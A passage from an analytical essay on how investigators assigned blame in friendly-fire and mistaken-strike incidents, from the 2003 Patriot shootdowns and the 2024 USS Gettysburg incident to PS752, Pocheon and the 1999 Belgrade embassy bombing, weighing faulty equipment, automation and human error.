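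| Autonomous operation | Left the battery without a full picture of the airspace | Equipment; perhaps command |
| Patriot IFF procedures | One set of IFF codes missing from the battery | Procedures and training |
| The Tornado's IFF | Had a fault that the aircrew did not know about | Equipment and software |
| Routes and airspace control | Took no account of where the Patriot batteries were | Procedures; perhaps command |
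| Orders and instructions | Gave aircrew misleading guidance on flying without IFF | Procedures and training |

The list contains no mistake by the soldiers who fired. The board found that they had followed their rules for dealing with anti-radiation missiles and completed their training. It criticised the training itself, which had covered generic threats but not the particular threats in Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm.

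The programmers had based the classification criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which lets the same software protect a battery wherever the Army sends it. But broader criteria also match more ordinary flights. The Tornado met them by starting a normal approach at the published speed and height.

In the board's list, "autonomous" refers to the battery working apart from its battalion, not to whether the computer could launch by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. This made it hard to find out whether a friendly aircraft was due. Soldiers had the power to reject the computer's label, but in practice that power was of little use without a way to check whether the label was correct.

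The aircraft's IFF had passed a check before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send queries in Mode 4, the encrypted form, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought the missing codes had made the accident more likely, though they may have made no difference, because a power failure could have prevented the aircraft from responding in either mode.

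US Central Command announced the result of its own investigation on 14 May 2004, the day the British published their summary. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command attributed the misidentification to a failure in the Tornado's transponder, the part of the IFF system that replies to queries. Investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody was charged or disciplined. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament the same day that "no single cause was to blame".

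Both governments cleared the crew but explained the accident differently. The American announcement gave a single cause, which was on the British aircraft. The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but five of the eight factors it listed concerned Patriot and how the Army ran it. Those faults would have endangered other aircraft whose transponders failed. The British explanation is better because it accounts for why a missing transponder reply was enough to cause two deaths.

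### The loss of the US Navy F/A-18

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, near Karbala in central Iraq, when a Patriot battery identified one of them as an Iraqi missile. The battery told the air-defence command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the fighting, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

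The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports, from Central Command's summary, that operators at the two batteries and the command centre became "increasingly confident" that they were watching one hostile missile as their reports agreed with each other. On the Vincennes, too, people had become more confident in a wrong label as more of them repeated it. The agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared because both batteries used the same kind of system, so a fault in the radar or software that misled one could also mislead the other. The command centre had no independent view of the aircraft when it judged their reports.

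Central Command's summary did not explain why two batteries had misidentified an aircraft as a missile. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that Central Command found soldiers had broken standard launch procedures but released no details. A spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. The result came out more than 20 months after White's death, partly because General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

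The two Patriot cases therefore ended the same way for the people involved, although the crew had followed their rules in one and soldiers had broken some at Karbala. Without details of the Karbala breach, it is impossible to tell whether following the rules would have saved White.

### What the Defense Science Board and John Hawley added

The Defense Science Board's task force, led by a retired Marine general and an engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, worked from August 2003 to June 2004. It studied Patriot's performance throughout the campaign and had no role in deciding discipline. It judged that performance favourably overall. Patriot crews had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Patriot had also been involved in three friendly-fire incidents, the two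 shootdowns and one in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. The task force often lacked the data to establish exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls.

One problem was Mode 4 IFF (identification friend or foe), which "performed very poorly". Training exercises had exposed this many times, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Another problem was poor sharing of information between Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships. Commanders tended to assume that these systems routinely exchanged and matched their tracks. The links and software to do so did not exist, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", in the panel's words.

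The remaining shortfall was in Patriot's design and use. Its operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The panel accepted that defending against a heavy missile attack would require such a design. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days while Patriot engaged nine missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile.

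Because friendly flights so outnumbered enemy missiles, even a very accurate classifier would be dangerous. Suppose the computers mislabelled only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 flights, they would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missile symbols would be wrong. The true error rate is not public, and many batteries might see the same flight, giving the computers several chances to mislabel it. The panel estimated that the possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions.

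The panel wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the system's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. SpaceNews summarised this as a finding that Patriot had been given too much autonomy. That is a reasonable reading, but more control would not by itself have helped the crew that fired on the Tornado. They had a minute to act, a symbol that identified the aircraft as a missile, and a poor radio connection. More control helps only if the crew also has better information, so the panel's complaint about isolated batteries is at least as important as its complaint about automation.

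John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot losses, attributed the crews' uncritical trust in the system to its designers and the Army. He argued that the Army had automated the engagement without thinking enough about the job this left for people. Soldiers had to supervise a machine that was nearly always right through long, dull shifts, then catch a rare mistake in seconds. Drills taught them how to run the system but not enough about how it could fail. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, are consistent with his argument.

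### What changed after 2003

The British changes concerned the aircraft and the airspace. The board made 12 recommendations, including more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between route planners and operations staff. The head of RAF Strike Command added that an air-defence or control unit should test every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit should warn the crew of every kind of IFF failure. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was carrying these out. It had no power over Patriot's software, and could only send the board's report to the American investigators and ask British liaison officers to follow up.

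The panel said the main remedies on the American side still had to be carried out: fixing Mode 4, connecting the batteries to other sensors, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control. It expected some of these to come with MEADS, which was being developed with European companies to replace Patriot by about 2015. The United States never bought MEADS and kept Patriot in service.

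### The Gettysburg fires on its own carrier's jets

Two decades later, failures of IFF and data-sharing contributed to another shootdown, this time at sea. The Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like the Vincennes, ran air and missile defence for the ships around the carrier Harry S. Truman. In December 2024 the group was in the Red Sea fighting the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been firing missiles and drones at ships. The Navy released a censored report of its command investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the document ran to 152 pages and that a rear admiral from a different carrier group oversaw the investigation.

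On the evening of 21 December the Truman launched air strikes on Yemen. The cruiser Gettysburg had taken no part in planning them, and many people in its combat information centre did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down for about three hours. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to hunt drones and missiles. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this had surprised him and that he had called his superiors to raise his concern.

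The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists several things that went wrong while the jets were returning: a shift change in the combat information centre, a helicopter landing that forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage, a radar fault on the aircraft watching the area from above, and a malfunction of the cruiser's IFF. Some of the Gettysburg's crew believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. Two Super Hornets, the current version of the F/A-18, appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

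The Gettysburg fired two missiles at about 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, in the early hours of 22 December locally. The crew of the leading jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, saw one missile turn towards them, ejected just before it hit, and survived. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second Super Hornet and exploded in the sea. The cruiser was also tracking a third friendly jet as a target but did not fire at it.

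On the carrier, the group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had earlier shown a cruise missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Almost five minutes passed before the officer in charge of the watch ordered a cease-fire. So at about the time the cruiser was firing, someone in the group could see data that contradicted its identification of the target.

In the Tornado case, Patriot's computer had labeled the aircraft a missile. In accounts of the Gettysburg report, the system instead failed to identify the aircraft as friendly, and the crew assumed they were seeing the threat they expected. The equipment faults were still extensive. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators on IFF returns that were out of date, replies that never appeared on the display, and replies that the system could not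 match with tracks from the group's shared radar network. These problems came and went for weeks. Reports of them did not travel properly up the chain of command, and the people on watch that night did not know that the IFF was failing.

Some of the problems were in software that other ships also used. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct deficiencies in Aegis. They had also started 15 training initiatives.

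### How the Navy weighed equipment, training and the captain

The investigators found that the ships had practised together too little. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise to two days, and the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group. They also faulted a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. According to the findings in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. The investigators thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the shot at the other Super Hornet.

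The investigators judged the captain most severely. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reported their conclusion that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, and that his team could not help him regain an accurate picture. But they found the decision wrong given all the information available to him.

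The investigators counted the faulty IFF and data links and the crew's weak skills among the circumstances of the decision, but added that the captain had "the ability to have understood and mitigated both". In their view, a captain whose identification equipment is unreliable has to demand better evidence before he fires, so the defects made his decision look worse rather than excusing it.

That is fair for the ship's own recurring faults. The IFF had been failing for weeks, and a captain responsible for the whole group's air defence ought to have known how little the absence of a friendly reply meant. It is less fair for code that was defective across the fleet, which no captain could repair. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the fault when he signed off on the report. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total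 risk" from the group's equipment and proficiency, and he thought an accurate assessment would have led people to ask more questions.

The official summary included little of this. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) listed inadequate joint training, a lack of backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group, but left out both the equipment and the software. The Aviationist reported that no mechanical failures had contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF malfunction it describes a few paragraphs later. Central Command's announcement about the Tornado also left out the faults in the firing side's software. It named a broken transponder on the victim's aircraft but did not mention Patriot's classification criteria.

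The Navy blacked out names and punishments. A senior officer said there had been "accountability actions" across all the operators involved, and added, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." Some of the aircrew already thought there was too little accountability, and investigators gave this as a reason details of the shootdown had leaked onto social media.

Nothing public shows that Hodges lost his command because of the shootdown, though he may have received a reprimand. Several outlets reported that the Navy relieved him in January 2025, but the Navy uses "relieved" for routine handovers as well as dismissals. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) describes an ordinary handover, with speeches, after almost two years in command. The Washington Times (2025) also described his tour as a standard one. By contrast, the Navy openly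 announced that it had removed the Truman's captain for loss of confidence after the carrier hit a merchant ship in February 2025.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

Official statements about friendly fire in the war with Iran identify who fired but do not yet divide the blame. CENTCOM announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on the night of 1 March, US time, during an Iranian attack. All six crew members survived. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that Congressional Research Service data also list the jets as friendly-fire losses. According to the defence publisher Janes, a press claim that a single Kuwaiti fighter shot down all three remains uncorroborated. If the claim is true, the case may have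 little to do with automated ground defences.

An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). That phrase does not specify whether the error came from a pilot, a sensor or a data link.

### Did the software faults reduce anyone's blame?

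The Patriot crews escaped blame, but there is little evidence that this was because the software was at fault. Central Command cleared the soldiers who shot down the Tornado because it found that they had followed procedure. In the F/A-18 case, it decided not to discipline anyone, without publicly explaining the misidentification. The criticism of Patriot's software came from the British board and the Defense Science Board, neither of which had the authority to punish or excuse American soldiers.

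In the Gettysburg case, investigators described the technical faults at length but also blamed people, and they criticised the crew for relying too much on information from the ship's technology. Patriot crews had also relied too much on their system, but the Army had trained them to do so. Whether investigators treated trust in a machine as a failing seems to have depended largely on whether the crew's instructions had called for it.

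There are better reasons for judging the captain, Hodges, more harshly than the Patriot crew in Kuwait. The crew were nearly cut off, believed a missile was coming at them and had a minute to act. Hodges commanded a cruiser and a carrier group's air defences, could consult his superiors and other ships, and knew that friendly jets had been flying that night. These differences would justify a harsher judgement even if their equipment had been equally bad.

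The inquiries do not explain why the people responsible for the equipment received so little scrutiny. The British board criticised the breadth of Patriot's criteria without saying who had chosen them. The Defense Science Board knew that exercises had repeatedly exposed the weakness of Mode 4, but named nobody who had let it continue. Navy officials discussing the defects in Aegis praised the contractors for correcting them quickly. An inquiry can reconstruct a captain's decision from one night's records, but tracing a software defect would require examining years of design choices, test results and budgets, and none of these inquiries published such a history.

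## Who was blamed when a setting or a coordinate was wrong?

After the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns, investigators had faulty software or equipment to consider. In three other mistaken strikes, the equipment largely worked as its makers intended, but a person had given it a wrong position or direction. In Afghanistan in 2001, a US controller apparently sent a bomber his own position instead of the enemy's. In Tehran in 2020, by Iran's account, a crew moved a missile launcher and left its direction setting more than 100 degrees off. In South Korea in 2025, two pilots planned a bombing run with one wrong digit in a latitude. At Kunduz, by contrast, the gunship crew had entered the correct coordinates, but their cameras pointed elsewhere.

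### A battery change at Sayd Alim Kalay

On 5 December 2001, US Special Forces and Afghan fighters were fighting the Taliban near the village of Sayd Alim Kalay, north of Kandahar. A B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound JDAM, a bomb whose tail kit steers it by satellite navigation to a set of coordinates. It exploded about 100 metres from the American and Afghan troops, killing three Americans and five Afghans and wounding 19 Americans, according to the US government's *Defense Department Report, December 5*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire* reported six Afghan deaths and about 40 injured. Hamid Karzai, who soon became Afghanistan's interim leader, was among the injured. According to the Monitor, a JDAM should land within 13 metres of its target, and friendly troops should be at least a quarter of a mile away.

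The following March, a Pentagon source gave the Washington Post an explanation, Dawn's *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002) reported. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002) gives the steps. An Air Force controller on the front line was using a hand-held satellite-navigation receiver to locate the Taliban. He calculated the target's position in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy jets, then again in decimal degrees, the format the Air Force wanted. The battery was low, so he changed it. He did not know that the receiver calculated its own position whenever it came on, and he passed that position to the bomber.

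This default is sensible for a navigation aid, because a soldier who switches one on usually wants to know where he is. But the controller was also using it to find a point some distance away, and on a small screen both positions appear as strings of digits. He had an earlier position for the target, but comparing it with the new one would have meant converting between formats during a battle.

The other available checks were weak against this mistake. He could have caught it by plotting the coordinates on a map, if he had the time. Having the aircrew read the coordinates back would have missed it, because they would have repeated the wrong numbers correctly. Controllers normally also tell aircrew where the nearest friendly troops are, but as a direction and distance from the target, which would have sounded normal. A crew could have noticed the conflict only if it had a separate record of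 where the Americans were.

Keeter reported that Central Command and the Air Force assembled a team to review the incident. By late March 2002 Central Command had still not explained publicly how the coordinates got mixed up or who had relayed them, so what the public knows about who was at fault comes largely from an unnamed official's account of one man's confusion. No penalty is publicly known. StrategyPage called the error understandable, which seems right, because other people had chosen the start-up default and the services' different formats, and both contributed to it.

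### The misaligned launcher in Tehran

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that US forces used. Iran expected retaliation, so it put its air defences on high alert and placed mobile missile launchers around Tehran, but it left the capital's airspace open. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Imam Khomeini airport at 6:12 a.m. An Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps launcher fired two missiles at it, killing all 176 people aboard.

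Iran's Civil Aviation Organization traced the error to the launcher's relocation at 4:54. After moving it, the crew had to realign it so that the bearings on its display matched true directions on the ground. DW quoted the organization's finding of "a human error in following the procedure". According to the organization's *Factual Report* of July 2020, every direction the operator saw was 107 degrees too large, a figure its final report changed to 105 in March 2021.

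The figures in the earlier report show the effect of this. The operator saw a target to his west-south-west, at a bearing of 250 degrees, flying north-east on a course of 52 degrees, as if it were arriving from the direction of Iraq. Subtracting 107 degrees from each figure gives a bearing of 143 degrees and a course of 305, which puts the aircraft to the south-east, where the airport was, heading north-west like any other departure.

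The operator reported the target to a coordination centre and fired without receiving a reply. This breached Iran's own procedure, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020). He fired again 30 seconds later because the target was still on its path. Rappler reported that the investigators also thought he could have recognised an airliner despite the false direction. Their view was reasonable, because a wrong bearing does not change an aircraft's height, speed or distance. The aircraft's transponder was working, and air traffic controllers were receiving its position.

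Several checks could therefore have kept the bad alignment from leading to the missile launches: the alignment procedure, the operator's reading of the other data, and the coordination centre's approval. The *Factual Report* acknowledged that the "hazard chain" could have been controlled if other planned measures had worked. But Iran's final account of the military side concentrated on the operator.

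Canada, which had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, appointed a team of officials to examine the case using public evidence and classified intelligence. Their report, Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), accepts more of Iran's account than its tone suggests. The team thought the misalignment likely and had no information to contradict the claim that the operator fired without approval. It found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown. It disagreed with Iran mainly about whether the operator's mistakes were enough to explain 176 deaths.

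The Canadians argued that the operator's immediate superiors should have noticed so large an error. Nine flights had left the airport earlier that night. If the operator had asked about them, as Iran's procedures required, his superiors would have heard about aircraft apparently coming from the wrong direction and could have corrected the alignment or stood him down. This argument depends on the launcher having been switched on. Iran said the launcher was on standby from the move until 6:07, five minutes before Flight 752 took off. FlightGlobal reported that the four departures after the move all left between 5:00 and 5:39, so by Iran's account the crew would not have tracked them with the bad alignment.

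The Canadian team doubted the standby claim because a unit on high alert would normally start operating as soon as it had moved. That inference is reasonable, but it is not proof. The team concedes in its chapter *COMMAND AND CONTROL FAILURES* that turning the radar off would have made the misalignment harder to notice. Iran's version still does not clear the commanders, because it means they brought a launcher into service beside an international airport, minutes before a departure, without anyone making sure it was pointing where its display indicated.

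Iran's account is also weak on communications. Iranian officers suggested that the operator could not get an answer because the command system was overloaded. The Canadians found that plausible and saw no evidence of jamming. But an overloaded network is a fault in equipment and planning, and senior officers could have expected heavy traffic on a night when they were waiting for an American attack.

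The Canadian case is strongest on the airspace, where it relies least on secret evidence. Iran had judged the risk of misidentifying an airliner to be low, and only one precaution applied to Flight 752. Air traffic controllers had to coordinate with the air-defence forces before letting an aircraft start its engines. Someone in the military should therefore have known that an airliner was about to leave, but the launcher's crew still fired. Iran did not warn airlines about the area around Tehran. It issued notices about other routes at 9:19 and 10:23, hours after the crash.

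Both Iran and Canada had a stake in the findings. Iran's accident investigators worked within its civil aviation authority and roads ministry. Canada was seeking reparations, and it had no access to the site or the witnesses. Transport Canada's *Background Overview of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* describes Iran's report as exposing gaps in the international rules, which had left Iran to investigate an attack by its own forces. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, wrote in a message published with the forensic report that senior officials must not hide behind "a handful of low-ranking scapegoats".

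Iran's judiciary announced in April 2023 that a court had sentenced ten members of the armed forces. The launcher's commander received 13 years in prison, and the other nine between one and three years. The association of victims' families rejected the court as illegitimate and blamed senior officials for keeping the airspace open. Many relatives believe the attack was deliberate, though the Canadian team's evidence does not establish that.

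A severe penalty for firing without clearance is defensible, since the operator still needed permission to shoot even though the misalignment made the target look hostile. The families' complaint about rank is also sound, because the officials who left airliners flying past launchers on high alert had hours to reconsider, while the operator had very little time.

### One digit at Pocheon

On 6 March 2025, two South Korean KF-16 fighters dropped eight 500-pound bombs on a residential part of Pocheon, about 40 km north of Seoul, during a live-fire exercise with US forces. Nobody died, but the city later estimated that 52 people were injured, 38 of them civilians, according to The Korea Times' *Two Air Force unit commanders additionally booked over accidental jet bombing* (2025).

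When the pilots planned the attack the day before, the lead pilot read out the coordinates and his wingman typed them into mission-planning software. The minutes of latitude were entered as 00 instead of 05, with the decimal unchanged. The air force could not establish whether the leader had misread the figure or the wingman had mistyped it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Friendly Fire Accident Due to Missing Target Confirmation Procedure 3 Times*.

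A minute of latitude, which is a sixtieth of a degree, covers about 1.85 km on the ground, so lowering the figure by five minutes moved the aim point about 9.3 km south. If the pilots had instead typed 0 for 5 in the third decimal place of the minutes, the aim point would have moved only about nine metres. The two mistakes look equally small on a screen, and both produce a valid coordinate.

The pilots then missed an unusually long series of chances to notice the error. The table combines the air force's findings of 10 March with those the defence ministry announced on 14 April, as The Asia Business Daily's *Air Force Friendly Fire Incident* reported them.

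| Stage | What could have exposed the error | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The altitude the software calculated for the target | The pilots replaced it with the 2,035 feet given in the training plan |
| Planning | A printed card listing the coordinates | It failed to print; the wingman wrote a correct card by hand, but nobody compared it with the screen |
| Loading the jets | A comparison of the two aircraft | The wingman's data cartridge failed, so he typed in the correct figures from the card; the leader's jet kept the wrong ones |
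| Final coordinate check | The card, which both pilots had | The leader did not see that his jet's figures differed from it |
| Approach | The ground below | The leader noticed that it looked different from earlier training, but trusted the display |
| Release | A visual check of the target | The leader skipped it to drop on time |
| Release | The wingman's correct coordinates | He was concentrating on formation and dropped with the leader |

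Two pieces of equipment failed. One failure left no printout, which ruled out an easy comparison. The other, a broken cartridge, helped, because one of the jets would not otherwise have had the right coordinates.

The software had calculated an altitude for the wrong location, and the pilots corrected it to match the plan, but the latitude still differed from the plan. They evidently treated the odd altitude as a minor error, when it was the only clue the software had produced that the location was wrong.

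The leader also radioed "target in sight" although he had not visually confirmed it, according to The Korea Times' *3 missed opportunities to fix error resulted in KF-16s' accidental airstrike* (2025). The weather was good enough to see the target. The planning software does not explain that radio call, which is much harder to excuse than the wrong digit.

South Korea looked further up the ranks than the other two countries had. Five days after the bombing, the air force removed two unit commanders, a colonel and a lieutenant colonel. Two days later, military investigators registered the pilots as criminal suspects, and the defence ministry named the wrong entry as "the direct cause", according to Bernama's *Two Air Force Pilots Booked Over Accidental Fighter Jet Bombing* (2025). The pilots lost their flying status for a year. Straight Arrow News reported that they faced up to five years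 in prison or a fine if convicted.

In April the investigators also booked the two commanders for negligent supervision, which the ministry confirmed to Stars and Stripes (2025). The commanders had not checked the flight plan or the pilots' readiness, and the investigators found a significant causal link between that neglect and the bombing. They cited nine more people for failings such as late reporting. Headquarters had learned of the coordinate error three minutes after the bombs fell, but the head of the air force's operations command did not hear of the bombing for another 14 minutes. He received a warning. The chief of staff, General Lee Young-su, said publicly that all the responsibility was his.

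The ministry also identified the training as a cause. The pilots were supposed to rehearse the route that the mission commander would fly, but they decided this did not apply to them during practice. They therefore had to enter new coordinates the day before the exercise, which made a mistake more likely. The finding concerns procedures and training as well as operators, because a supervisor who had read the plan could have caught the problem.

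### Why a missing warning so often becomes human error

A particular person mistypes a digit at a particular time, and an investigator can find the error by comparing what was entered with what the plan required. A default that worked as designed leaves no malfunction to find, and a warning that was never built leaves no trace. To call either one a cause, the investigator has to compare the device with a better one that the unit never had. That comparison takes engineering knowledge, and its conclusion is easier to dispute than a wrong number.

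Written procedures also make operators easier to blame. South Korean pilots had to compare the coordinates on the screen with those on the card, and Iranian crews had to align their launchers and obtain clearance. Organisations often write such rules because the machine does not do the checking. Once the rule exists, an error the machine might have prevented is also a breach of procedure, so investigators can correctly find that someone broke the rule and look no further. Authority matters too, because the commanders who order these inquiries can suspend a pilot within days but may have no power over the people who write the software.

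Software could have caught all three errors using information that somebody already had. The receiver could have labelled its start-up figures as the user's own position. An air-defence network could have compared the launcher's tracks with the aircraft that controllers had just cleared to leave. The planning program could have warned that the target for live bombs was outside the training range, but the reported findings from Pocheon do not mention any such warning. An out-of-date database record gets through for lack of a similar check, because software processes an old location in the same way as a new one.

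A good argument against simply adding alarms is that soldiers who needed their position under fire would be annoyed at having to confirm a prompt every time the receiver came on, and would soon press the button without reading. The Pocheon pilots had an anomaly in front of them and typed over it. Blocking impossible or forbidden targets is likely to work better than prompting a busy person to think again, although it requires accurate boundaries and an emergency override.

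"Human error" is also too broad a label, because it covers both slips and decisions. Typing 00 for 05 was a slip that deserved little blame. Reporting an unseen target and firing without an answer from headquarters were decisions, and it would be fair to blame people for them even if the equipment had been badly designed. When South Korea's ministry called the coordinate entry the direct cause, it gave more weight to a slip that either pilot might have made than to the leader's decision to report a target he had not seen.

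The remedies announced by the South Korean air force mostly add human checks. Pilots flying together must confirm the target coordinates with each other before the final attack, a dedicated ground controller must verify them, and commanders must attend briefings and hear flight plans in person. The ground controller is probably the most useful addition, because that person doesn't have to hold formation or release a bomb on time.

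## Who was blamed when the intelligence or the damage estimate was wrong?

The pilots at Pocheon entered a number that differed from their plan, but in Belgrade in 1999 and in Hawija, Iraq, in 2015, crews bombed the points they were ordered to bomb, and the errors were in the plans. American planners had mistaken the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a Yugoslav military office. The target at Hawija was an Islamic State (ISIS) bomb factory, but the estimate of zero civilian deaths did not account for the explosives inside it, and at least 70 civilians died.

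### How a street address became coordinates

In March 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, CIA officers proposed bombing the headquarters of a military procurement agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement. They had its address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti in New Belgrade, but satellite-guided bombs need coordinates, and none of the three maps they used marked the building.

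An intelligence officer in Washington therefore worked out where number 2 should be. The officer took three buildings with known addresses about a mile to the east, drew parallel lines from them across Bulevar Umetnosti, and assumed that the same street numbers applied where the lines crossed it. The US envoy Thomas Pickering explained to the Chinese government that this works only if parallel streets have matching numbers, with odd and even on the same sides (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, 1999). Some of those assumptions were wrong, and the method led to the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the directorate.

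The officer had located the building with a technique that soldiers learn for finding their way in the field. In his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), CIA director George Tenet told a House committee that the technique gives only an approximate location and that nobody should use it for aerial targeting. The agency did not normally assemble target files with coordinates on its own, and it had no guidelines for doing so. The CIA reviewed the nomination at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The file went to the military without any warning that the location was an estimate.

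Shortly before midnight on 7 May, a B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound JDAMs on the embassy, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff.

### Why the later checks missed the embassy

China had moved its embassy in 1996 from a site about four miles away. American officials had visited the new building, and its address was in the phone book. A 1997 US report also gave the correct address, but nobody had entered it in the military or intelligence databases. Tenet said analysts built these databases to catalogue targets, so embassies received little attention. Managers often cut database work first when resources were tight.

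The file went through several more checks:

- Reviewers at US European Command compared the coordinates on the target sheet with what a mapping-agency analyst had put into the database. Tenet called this a "circular process", because it could not expose an error made before the data went in.
- Staff looked for the site on the "no-hit list", an early no-strike list. According to Pickering, nobody had built this list independently of the target databases, so it had the embassy at the old address too.
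- Staff assessed the likely damage to sensitive buildings nearby, but used the same incomplete data about where those buildings were.
- Analysts studied satellite images. These were a separate source, but they showed an office building without visible flags or seals.
- The Pentagon reviewed the file again and found nothing that the European review had missed.

One person did have separate information, a CIA officer whose job did not include this target. He remembered reading some years earlier that the directorate was a block away, though he never suspected that the targeted building was an embassy. On 4 May he called an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target, and that evening he found more evidence that he was right. He then left for two days of training. When he returned on 7 May, he discovered that the building was on that night's target list, and by the time he reached someone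 in Naples the bomber was on its way. Officers there said they understood him to mean that the building still belonged to the directorate and was a legitimate target.

Julian Dixon, the senior Democrat on the House committee, called this episode irrelevant to finding and correcting the problems in the targeting process. He was right that a lucky phone call would not have proved that the process worked, but the call suggests that the process lacked a routine way to consult people who knew Belgrade.

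### Who paid for the Belgrade error

Pickering told the Chinese that the bomber's crew was not responsible. That is hard to dispute, since the crew could not have recognised an embassy at night from that height. He blamed errors in several parts of the government. Tenet accepted "ultimate responsibility" for the intelligence failure and kept his job. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre, in *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (1999), promised to change the targeting procedures. The government also began requiring its agencies to report whenever a foreign embassy moved.

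The CIA announced penalties in April 2000, after its inspector general and an internal accountability board had reviewed its staff's conduct. It dismissed one mid-level employee. Six others, including a senior official and four managers, received punishments ranging from oral warnings to letters of reprimand, according to The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing*. Tenet praised the officer who had raised doubts. According to Swan's *CIA-Embassy* (2000), the agency conceded that people at all levels of responsibility shared the blame. No comparable penalties at the Defense Department are publicly known, although its reviewers had approved the file.

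One of the CIA officers later sued under a pseudonym. His lawyers said the agency had "falsely blamed" mid- and lower-ranking staff, and he claimed his boss could have prevented the bombing by checking with people who knew the city, according to the Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*. He had an interest in saying so, but Tenet had already told Congress that someone should have consulted the employees who knew where the embassy was.

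China never accepted that the bombing was a mistake. CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing* reported in June 1999 that the Chinese government had said the United States must have known where the embassy was, and had called for severe punishment of those responsible. China rejected the US explanation again after the CIA announced its penalties. China was right that many Americans knew the location, as Tenet admitted, but the public evidence suggests that the people who built and checked the target file did not.

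### What a collateral damage estimate calculates

A Dutch inquiry into the Hawija strike, led by the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager, described how the US military estimates collateral damage (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025). Planners enter the details of the weapon and the target, then look for civilian buildings inside the hazard area, the zone that the explosion could affect. At each of the method's five levels, they check whether a different bomb, a delayed fuse or another angle of attack could lower the risk.

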